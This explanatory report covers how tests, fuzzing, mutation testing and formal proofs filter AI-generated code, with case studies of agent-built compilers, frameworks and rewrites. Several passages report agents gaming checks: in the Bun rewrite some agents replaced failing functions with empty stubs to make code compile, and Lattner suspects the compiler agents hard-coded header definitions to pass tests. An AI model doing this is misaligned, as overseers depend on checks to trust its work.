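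It is unclear whether models' errors become more independent as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. Both findings may be right, because Kim's group compared which wrong answers models chose, while Nogueira's group compared which tests their programs failed. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

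A test writer's accuracy may matter more than which model family it comes from. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading the verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

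In the delivery example, the same drop in correlation would raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 88% to 89%. Halving both error rates to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would raise that share to 95%. Most of that improvement would come from better programs, since 90% would be correct before any testing.

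## Which filters are stronger than ordinary tests?

An ordinary test needs someone to choose an input and work out the right output. A wrong program passes if nobody chose an input that exposes it, or if the test and the program contain the same mistake. Stronger filters get the inputs, the right outputs or both from another source.

### Checking a rule on random inputs

Property-based testing replaces expected answers with a rule that every output must obey. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) describes such rules as "executable formal specifications", which a computer checks against many automatically generated inputs. The method began with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell.

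For the sorting function, the rule is the usual formal specification: the output must be in increasing order and must be a permutation of the input. A generator makes, say, a thousand random lists, and the computer runs the candidate program on each and checks both conditions. The function that always returns the empty list fails on the first nonempty list. The program that stores the answers to three tests fails almost as quickly, because the lists are new each time.

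A rule also makes it easy to run many tests. 1,840 random tests are enough, by the learning-theory bound, to screen out programs that fail on more than 1% of inputs from a million candidates. Someone would have to work out 1,840 answers for ordinary tests, but a rule takes only a few lines of code. However, the bound then applies to the inputs the input generator makes, which may not resemble the ones users supply.

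Suppose a candidate program sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers. If the test generator makes lists of ten numbers and picks each number at random from the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, only about one list in 95 million contains a repeat, so a thousand lists will almost certainly miss the bug. If it picks numbers from 1 to 20, about 93% of the lists contain a repeat, and the first list will probably expose the bug.

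The rule itself can also be incomplete. If it requires only that the output be in order, the empty-list function passes however many random lists it's tested on. Metamorphic testing, a related method, checks how two outputs relate. For example, shuffling a list shouldn't change the sorted result. This helps when nobody knows the right output, but the empty-list function passes that check too.

Few programs have a rule for checking their output as simple as the one for sorting. The correct output of a payroll program depends on tax law, and the only complete way to check it may be to compare it with the output of another payroll program.

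### Comparing two programs

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. For example, a programmer can check a new, fast multiplication routine against ordinary multiplication on random numbers (Computer Things newsletter). In a common version for data structures, the second program is simpler and more obviously correct, but slower or otherwise unfit for real use (fanf, 2025).

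A trusted program for sorting could try the orderings of a list one by one until it finds one that is increasing. A list of ten numbers has about 3.6 million orderings, so the program is extremely slow, but it is short enough for a person to check by eye. If its output differs from the candidate's, at least one of them is wrong.

When Anthropic's agents built their C compiler, they compared it with GCC, an established compiler. Most new software has no existing equivalent to compare it with. A model can also write a second program for the comparison, but the two programs may share a mistake. If both sort numbers as text, both will put 10 before 9, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

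Differential testing can also reject correct programs if the specification allows more than one answer. If the task is to sort people by age, two people of the same age can appear in either order, and a correct candidate may put them in a different order than the trusted program does.

### Looking for crashes

Fuzzing needs no expected answers. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. It could catch a quicksort that always splits the list at its first element. In Python, a simple version crashes on a list of several thousand equal numbers because it calls itself once for each number and exceeds the recursion limit. A sorting function that always returns an empty list never crashes, so fuzzing alone would accept it.

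Random inputs often test very little. If a file format starts with a fixed four-byte marker, random bytes match it only about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the program rejects the rest before processing them further. Fuzzers therefore often start from valid files and alter them, or build inputs that follow the format.

Generated tests can be very effective when experts design them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes the methods of Centaur, a chip maker where he spent the first decade of his career. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were generating and running tests at all times for some 20 chip designers and 20 test engineers. The company had almost no hand-written tests and didn't review code by default. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu counts one logical bug that reached customers in seven and a half years.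 This is one employee's account of one company, and half of the engineers he mentions worked on testing full time.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to a working program, such as deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the test suite on each changed version. If every test still passes, either the change was harmless or the suite has a gap.

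The original suite for the sorting function runs the function on three lists and checks only that each output is in order. Replacing "return sorted(xs)" with "return []" produces a mutant that passes, so the tester learns that the suite needs a stronger check. Line coverage would not have revealed the gap, because the tests already run the function's only line.

Mutation testing can't reveal a gap in the tests that none of the mutants exposes. It also measures whether tests notice changes to a program, not whether they expect the right answers. Suppose a program wrongly drops repeated numbers and its author's tests expect that. Most mutants will fail those tests, so the suite will look strong even though it accepts a wrong program and rejects every correct one.

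Someone also has to decide which surviving mutants are harmless. There may be many, since more than a third of the random changes Schulte and colleagues made did not alter the test results.

### Catching faults in new changes

Meta has combined planted faults with differential testing. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to write "catching tests", which pass on the old version of the code and fail on the proposed new one. Such a failure may mean that the change broke something. Ordinary generated tests pass when a model writes them and guard against later mistakes.

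The more successful of the two versions works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the engineer wanted to do.
2. The model lists mistakes that someone could make while doing it.
3. It plants each mistake in the old code, which gives a set of mutants.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on a mutant.
5. The system runs those tests on the real change and keeps any that fail.

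If an engineer rewrote the sorting function to make it faster, the model might list "drops repeated numbers" as a risk and write a test with the list [5, 5, 1]. The old function would pass. If the new one returned [1, 5], it would fail, and the test would have caught a bug. But if the engineer had meant to remove repeats, the failure would be a false alarm.

The system found at least one such failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined. The simpler version, which treats the change itself as the planted fault, did so for 4.0%. An existing Meta system that also used planted faults, but did not take the change into account, did so for 1.6%.

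Most failing tests didn't reveal a bug. Becker and colleagues used rules and language models to remove likely false alarms, which cut human review by about 70%. They asked engineers about 41 of the failures. The engineers immediately confirmed eight as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

Those results don't show how many bugs the system missed. Because it treats the old code as correct, it can't find faults the old code already had, and it has little to compare when a change adds a new feature. False alarms would cause more trouble in a system that generated programs in bulk and discarded every candidate that failed. For example, if the task were to remove repeats, the test with [5, 5, 1] would reject every correct candidate.

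### Asking agents to use these techniques

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Luu tested whether adding "use property-based testing" to an agent's instructions gives a stronger filter. He gave agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the published standard for Zstd, a compression format, and asked them to implement it in the language Rust. The agents could not see the grading tests.

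Luu tried 26 instructions. One, which he called Default, didn't mention testing. Most of the others named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing, mutation testing or the proof checker Lean. He also tried four "skills", which are longer sets of instructions that an agent can read. He ran each of the 30 conditions 80 times at each of two effort levels.

In a follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model and added harder tasks. The percentages below are averages across the conditions.

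| Model and effort | Task | Programs that passed every hidden test | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | Zstd | about 63% | $3.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | Zstd | about 77% | $5.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | Zstd | over 99% | $1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pandoc, a document converter | none | about $90,000 for all runs |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Default did well above average, and naming a technique mostly made the results worse. The agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the named technique superficially:

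- **Fuzzing.** Most agents fed the program random bytes, which it rejected at once. Only 10 of 160 runs generated structured inputs, and five of those found real bugs.
- **Differential testing.** No agent wrote two full implementations to compare. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, agents wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both.
- **Formal methods.** Agents mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Some proofs with the tool Verus assumed that three numbers lay within a range and concluded that they lay within that range.
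- **Test-driven development.** Agents wrote about twice as many tests as usual, but their programs were correct less often than average.

Many tests used inputs that could not expose the bug. Zstd can split data into four streams, and agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up still passed. Other tests checked bit order using a sequence that was the same forwards and backwards.

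The best score came from a short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes. In it, he told agents to think of likely mistakes, then choose inputs on which a program with those mistakes would give different results from a correct one. He doesn't consider the skill a success, because agents almost never followed its instruction to work out risky parts again independently.

Differences between the techniques are also hard to separate from chance. One of Luu's instructions, the joke "Make no mistakes", scored slightly above Default although the agents behaved no differently. With 80 runs and a true success rate of 77%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. If all 30 conditions were equally good, the best would still typically beat the worst by about 19 points.

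GPT-6 Astra used the techniques more sensibly, and its fuzzing reached more of the code and found significant bugs. But nearly all its Zstd programs were correct whatever the instruction, so Luu couldn't tell whether the techniques helped. Using the better model made far more difference than any instruction. Cost divided by success rate was about $5.60 per correct program for GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort and about $1 for GPT-6 Astra.

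Luu then tried two harder tasks. The first was IMAP, a standard for reading email on a server, which had been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran GPT-6 Astra 80 times per condition. The default condition again did well, and some techniques gave somewhat better results at a higher cost.

The second was Pandoc. Agents could see some of its tests, and Luu kept others hidden for grading. He ran each condition only 25 times because of the cost. No condition produced a fully correct program after an average of about 14 rounds, so he compared the share of tests passed. Many techniques now did better than Default. Property-based testing libraries finally led to useful tests, and differential testing seemed to make agents examine the program's behaviour more carefully. Test-driven development did poorly again, scoring lower on the hidden tests than its visible scores suggested.

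Luu warns against reading much into the Pandoc ranking. The 25 Default runs may have been unlucky, early choices can affect everything an agent does later, and trivial changes to an instruction's wording can change the results. Pandoc is also only one program. He would want at least a hundred times as many runs to settle these questions, which would cost about $9 million at the same prices.

### Requiring a proof

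All of these methods sample a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every input, including those nobody would think to generate. A proof-based filter accepts a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a written specification and a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps, definitions or axioms.

One way to sort a list is to set aside its first number, sort the rest, and then insert the first number in the right place. To prove this correct, it is enough to prove three facts:

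1. The empty list is already sorted.
2. Inserting a number in the right place keeps an ordered list in order.
3. The insertion adds that number once and changes nothing else.

If the method works for all lists of some length, the second and third facts show that it works for lists with one more number. It works for the empty list, so it works for lists of every length. The empty-list function breaks the second condition of the specification, so a sound checker, which accepts only proofs of true statements, will not accept any proof that the function is correct.

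A sound proof checker accepts only programs that meet the specification, so f, the share of wrong candidates that pass, is zero relative to that specification. This holds however many programs the machines generate and however rarely they write a correct one. If only one candidate in a billion were correct, tests would have to reject all but about one in 100 billion wrong programs for an accepted program to have a 99% chance of being correct. The proof checker's guarantee also holds when the agents see the specification and work to satisfy it.

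A filter that requires a proof produces more false negatives than ordinary tests, because it rejects a correct program if nobody has found a proof for it. The machines need enough attempts to get both the program and the proof right. Bursuc and colleagues tested language models of 2025 on 12,504 formal specifications. The models got both right on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean often needs more of them written out, but the three sets of tasks also differed. Over the previous year, the success rate on verification alone in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96%.

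Everyday software is harder to specify than a benchmark problem. In *FVSpec*, Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,413 property-based tests from real Python projects and had agents translate them into specifications that Lean could check. The agents succeeded for 2,623 tests (35%), producing 9,415 specifications. They had to work out the rule each test expressed and describe the relevant Python behaviour in Lean, including side effects such as changing a file.

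### Errors in the specification

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification describes what the user wanted. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, the checker will accept a proof for a function that always returns an empty list. A specification can also be vacuous, so that every program meets it. For example, "For every list that has more than five elements and fewer than three, the output is in order" is true of any function, because no such list exists.

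Random testing can find some specification errors before anyone writes a proof. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that turns a task in plain English into a program with a proof in Lean. A language model first drafts the specification and about ten test cases. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, another model reviews it, and property-based tests search for wrong outputs that it would accept. For example, a test might try [1, 1] as the output of sorting [3, 1, 2]. If the specification accepts it, the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

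*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that property-based testing found missing requirements in about 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for generating verified code. LeetProof's developers also tried proving that each test case agreed with the specification, but even simple cases took a lot of work to prove in Lean.

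These tests still depend on someone knowing the right answers. In the example of the shop that ships orders over $50 free, a model that misreads the rule can write a specification, test cases and a program that all give free shipping on an order of exactly $50. The proof that the program meets the specification will be valid, but the shop will lose money on those orders.

### What a proof takes for granted

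A proof covers only the parts of a system that its theorems describe. The case of lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows how much this can matter. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, so the project also needed proofs about the compression format.)

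*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes using a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program nearly 106 million times.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had written theorems about. A 156-byte file whose listed size was several exabytes could crash the reader, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program, and could make a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

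A proof also depends on the hardware working correctly. A verified sorting function can return a wrong list if a faulty memory chip changes one of the numbers while the function runs.

Even the checker may have bugs. The security company Trail of Bits found one in Lean that allowed a very short fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Lean's definition of a function that cuts out part of a text gave an empty result for an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The fake proof used both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

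The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The fake proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, so anyone who accepts the proof must also trust the compiler. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list for this one included an extra axiom for that step. A filter can therefore reject such proofs automatically by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms. It must also reject "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof. These checks are especially important for bulk generation, since a short fake proof is likely to turn up well before a long real one.

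### Fermat's Last Theorem

The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of its Claude agents had written it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

People can trust the result without reading all 13 million lines. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Two independent programs also checked it, and one confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. That check matters because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would have been useless. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed the work and said that it proves the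 theorem with "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". He had been formalizing a different proof, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulated Anthropic on finishing first.

The agents also wrote the statements of the intermediate theorems, some of which were false. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. A false statement could waste time, but it couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean would not accept a proof of it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents received a fixed list of 60 statements, including the final theorem. A grader checked each submitted proof, so the agents couldn't succeed by proving something easier.

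The first proof used 29,511 theorems. If each had instead passed tests that left a 0.1% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would have been about 1 in 7 trillion. Errors don't accumulate this way with proofs. They also don't accumulate in a large program if each part has a proof and a further proof shows that the parts together meet the specification of the whole program. If one part returned a distance in metres and another expected feet, the proof about the whole program would fail, provided the specifications recorded the units.

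## Has the method produced whole working systems?

Few software projects have a specification complete enough for a proof checker. In several large projects in 2026, agents wrote nearly all the code, and ordinary tests determined which changes were kept. They include a C compiler, a web framework, a JavaScript runtime and a set of design and office apps. Only some of these projects are ready for serious use.

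### The Claude C compiler

In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

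The resulting compiler has about 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the shared code. It claimed a task by adding a small file to a common folder, made its changes, merged them with the other agents' changes and picked the next task. No agent was in charge of the others. Carlini specified parts of the design but not how to implement them.

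He spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback that agents got from them. He writes that the filter has to be "nearly perfect", or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

Sixteen agents could easily share the work while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, because each agent could take a different failing test. The Linux kernel was a single huge task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and 16 agents were no better than one.

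Carlini solved this with GCC. For each trial, a script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. When each trial rules out half the suspects, ten trials are enough to find one bad file among a thousand. Because the agents had different random files, they now found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents had to search for those pairs separately.

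Carlini lists several faults in the finished compiler:

- On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so it hands this stage to GCC.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It fails on some projects.
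- The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

He tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

### Brute force or repair?

Carlini's agents changed one program thousands of times, whereas AlphaCode generated each candidate from scratch. Each session started with the code from earlier sessions, so the tests checked changes to a program that already partly worked.

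Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) asks whether Anthropic has "commercialised monkeys typing on keyboards", and estimates how hard it would be to produce the compiler by generating all of it afresh on each attempt. If a model gets each of the 351 files right 90% of the time, it gets them all right about once in 10^16 attempts. Testing parts separately usually makes such a task much easier. If the compiler is split into 32 phases of 11 files, each phase has a 31% chance of being right on a single attempt, and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 13 attempts.

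The agents still generated text in bulk, writing 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler. If a line takes about ten tokens, that is roughly 140 times as much text as they kept, although much of it was reasoning, commands and documentation rather than rejected code.

More attempts did not make up for a weaker model. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project.

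The agents also had help that random typists lack. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes one reader who pointed out that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways around the agents' collisions. Others objected that Claude had learned from the compilers it was imitating. In reply to enthusiasts who compared the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years, Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, said that GCC already handled the whole C language in 1987. Later work on GCC added optimisations and support for new processors and changes to the language.

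### What the compiler's tests missed

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls it "a competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He was impressed that agents could keep so many connected parts consistent. He saw nothing new in the design, and he thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. (He doesn't hold this against it, having learned from GCC himself.)

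What worried him were signs that the agents had designed the compiler to pass its tests. *The Claude C Compiler* gives these examples:

- The optimiser works by re-reading the text of the assembly code, whereas compilers normally optimise a structured internal form of the program.
- The parser recovers poorly from errors in the user's code and gets some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler doesn't seem to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions and are much messier than ordinary code. The agents wrote the definitions that the tests needed directly into the compiler.

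Lattner considers the last problem the most serious, because it means that the compiler won't work well on programs unlike those in its test suite. He thought the compiler's public list of bugs confirmed this. In the first report on the list, "Hello world", the traditional first program in any language, didn't compile on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, because the compiler looked for two header files in the wrong place.

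Shape of Code describes the code as well organised and the number of rare C features it handles as surprising. But the compiler accepts many programs that it should reject, such as one that declares two variables with the same name in the same scope. Tests that contain only valid programs can't reveal this, because they never require the compiler to report an error. A free collection of tests for the C standard's 80 clauses on such errors could have been added.

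The compiler also contains code for an optimisation that calculates a repeated expression only once, but the optimisation never happens. Tests that compare outputs can't detect this either, because a program gives the same answers with or without the optimisation.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) gives the clearest example of code that passes its tests but is unusable. It compares a copy of SQLite built with Claude's compiler, CCC, to copies built with GCC. The CCC copy returned the right answer to every query and passed all five crash tests, but it took two hours and six minutes to finish a benchmark that GCC's unoptimised copy finished in 10.3 seconds.

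Nearly all of that time went on one query, which took 7,432 seconds, compared with 0.047 with GCC. The other 41 operations took about two minutes, roughly 12 times as long as with GCC. Claude's compiler uses registers poorly, but in a separate test that slowed a program only about fourfold. The 158,000-fold slowdown suggests that SQLite, when compiled with Claude's compiler, was doing far more work on that query, not just the same work more slowly. A test with a time limit would have caught the problem.

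The same comparison included the Linux kernel. Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini's kernel had worked, so the difference may come from the kernel's settings or from the version of the compiler, which agents were still changing.

### Cloudflare's vinext

A few weeks after the compiler, the internet company Cloudflare announced that one engineering manager and Claude had rebuilt Next.js in under a week. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, developed by Cloudflare's competitor Vercel. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the work took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100. The new framework, vinext, covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers.

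Faulkner's procedure was close to the one in the infinite-monkeys argument. He defined a task, and Claude wrote the code and tests. If the tests passed, the change was accepted. If not, Claude got the error messages and tried again. The project had more than 1,700 tests of individual functions and 380 that used a browser, many of them copied from Next.js. Other agents reviewed the changes. Faulkner still had to step in regularly, because Claude sometimes wrote plausible code that didn't behave like Next.js.

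He gives four reasons why it worked: Next.js has thorough documentation, it has thousands of tests, an existing tool called Vite already handled many of the hard parts, and the model was good enough. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. A more critical commenter, quoted by InfoQ (2026), said that Cloudflare couldn't have done it "without Next's very own tests."

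Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental, but a US government website was already using it. Within days, Vercel's chief executive, who posts as rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The security company Hacktron ran its own AI system on the code overnight and got 45 findings. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) lists 24 that a person confirmed, four of them rated critical, though many had the same cause. Vercel and Hacktron both stood to gain from the publicity, but Cloudflare did fix the bugs.

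The worst flaw could give one visitor another visitor's login session. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep their data separate. On Cloudflare's own platform, vinext stored the data for all requests in one shared place, so a second request could overwrite the first one's data while the first was waiting. Every test passed because the tests sent one request at a time.

In another bug, vinext saved each response to save time and reused it for later requests to the same address without checking who was asking. It could then send the first user's private profile to everyone else. According to Hacktron, Next.js avoids this with a rule that its developers added after real incidents but never documented. No test covered the rule, so the agents could not have learned of it from the documentation or the tests.

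In a third case, two parts of vinext, each reasonable by itself, interpreted the same web address differently. One decided whether the visitor needed to log in and the other chose which page to show, so a disguised address could get past the login check.

In March, the code-review company cubic ran thousands of agents on vinext for 24 hours. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) reports in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* that the agents found another critical way around its login checks. He thinks AI quickly produces a system that looks complete, and that most engineering time goes into the last 10%.

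In Hacktron's audits, first versions written by people are just as easy to break as those written by AI. A rewrite can also avoid some of the original's faults. In May, the developers of Next.js and the library React disclosed 12 vulnerabilities, six rated high. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) says that the latest version of vinext had none of them, partly because it lacks some of the features involved.

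Vinext did become a serious project, but that took much longer than a week. IT Writing's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* says the first beta came about 20 weeks after the announcement. The project's description, copied on Best of JS, says vinext can't yet replace Next.js for every application.

### Translating Bun

The most successful large project started with a working program. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such errors automatically. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude agents translated the whole program in 11 days in May, with about 64 working at once. He puts the cost at around $165,000.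 (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

Bun already had an unusually large test suite written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite ran more than 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on six platforms before Sumner merged it, and he made sure that no agent had deleted or skipped a test.

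He took other precautions besides running the tests. He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each translated file. They saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that had compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

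The agents also tried shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process in this way.

The translation introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before stopped working. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit. Another came from a check that also did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users download, so that version skipped the work, while the developers' version behaved correctly.

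Bun's developers have fixed all 19. By July, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs from the old one and ran 2% to 5% faster. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, partly because of repairs made after the translation. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

Other companies have since done similar work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several recent rewrites, including GitHub's move of the software behind its Copilot agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust.

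### The ArtCraft apps

ArtCraft began in the autumn of 2026 as an attempt to copy seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, and later expanded to office software. Its agents had no original source code to translate and no test suite from Adobe. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the project reached 2.6 million lines of Rust and 30,928 tests in its first 12 days of public history. People downloaded its files more than four million times.

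The developer at first predicted roughly complete parity with Adobe within a month. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that he later said the project was "not anywhere close to ready". According to the project's own plan, it was 45% ready for real work and would need an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more hours of agents' time to reach full parity.

Reviewers found the apps useful for some jobs. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the photo editor did real editing and the drawing program handled ordinary tasks. But performance was uneven, and some features stopped working when the reviewers went beyond a simple demonstration. They concluded that most professionals couldn't switch to the apps yet.

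ArtCraft's *PhotoCraft* reports that, in one of the project's own tests, the photo editor could open and save 134 of 135 real Photoshop files without changing a single byte. This is useful because users don't want to lose data, but it is weak evidence that the editor works, since a program that only kept a copy of each file and wrote it back would score 135 out of 135.

### The "million AI monkeys" dispute

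John Rush, an entrepreneur, argued in early 2026 that AI would end open source because it can rewrite any open-source project as new code that companies can sell as their own. He also expected companies to generate secondary software as marketing, and gave vinext as an example. Oren Eini, who develops the database RavenDB and blogs as Ayende, called this the "million AI monkeys" hypothesis and rejected it.

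Eini accepts that AI translates code well, and uses it for that. But he argues that a new line of code is worth almost nothing until someone has checked it. When people wrote code by hand, they checked much of it as they went. Now an agent can produce 15,000 lines in a few minutes, but checking them takes as long as it ever did. A mature project's code is worth more because years of use have exposed its faults. He notes that some of vinext's vulnerabilities were ones Next.js had already fixed.

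The four projects support parts of both arguments:

| Project | Time the agents took | Cost of the model | Main source of tests | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude C compiler | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | Existing compiler test suites and GCC | Demonstration |
| vinext | under a week | about $1,100 | Next.js's tests and new ones | Beta after about 20 weeks |
| Bun in Rust | 11 days | about $165,000 | Bun's own test suite | In production |
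| ArtCraft | 12 days for the first 2.6 million lines | not published | Tests written for the new apps | Useful for some tasks |

Bun is strong evidence for Rush's claim that AI can rewrite a large project. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year. If each cost $200,000, they would have cost $600,000, more than three times as much as the agents. Eini guessed that building a production-quality compiler with AI would cost about as much as writing one directly. Nobody has tested that guess for the compiler, but it doesn't seem to hold for translation.

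However, Bun's own developers did the rewriting, with a thorough test suite and expert knowledge of the old code. Rush's claim is about outsiders rewriting any project, including those with weak tests. The rewrite of chardet, a Python library that guesses a text file's encoding, is closer to what he describes. *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (2026) describes how chardet's maintainer replaced it with entirely new code that passed the same tests, then released that code under a less restrictive licence, over the original author's objection. So Rush is right that such rewrites happen, at least when someone who knows a small library well rewrites it.

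Eini's argument about checking fits all four projects. Generating the compiler cost about 20 cents a line, and generating Bun cost about 16. The agents finished the first version of vinext in a week, but the beta took another five months. Since the merge, Bun has gone through 11 rounds of security review, and fuzzers have run its parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 further proposed fixes. Agents also did much of this checking, which Eini doesn't account for. If checking can be automated too, it may become much cheaper, though people still review the fixes that come from Bun's fuzzers.

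### Would maintainers accept the code?

Eini also worries about upkeep. A program that works today will still have to change, and tests of its current behaviour don't show how hard that will be. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites at a point when Carlini could hardly add a feature without breaking another.

In 2026, METR studied this on a smaller scale by asking maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments.

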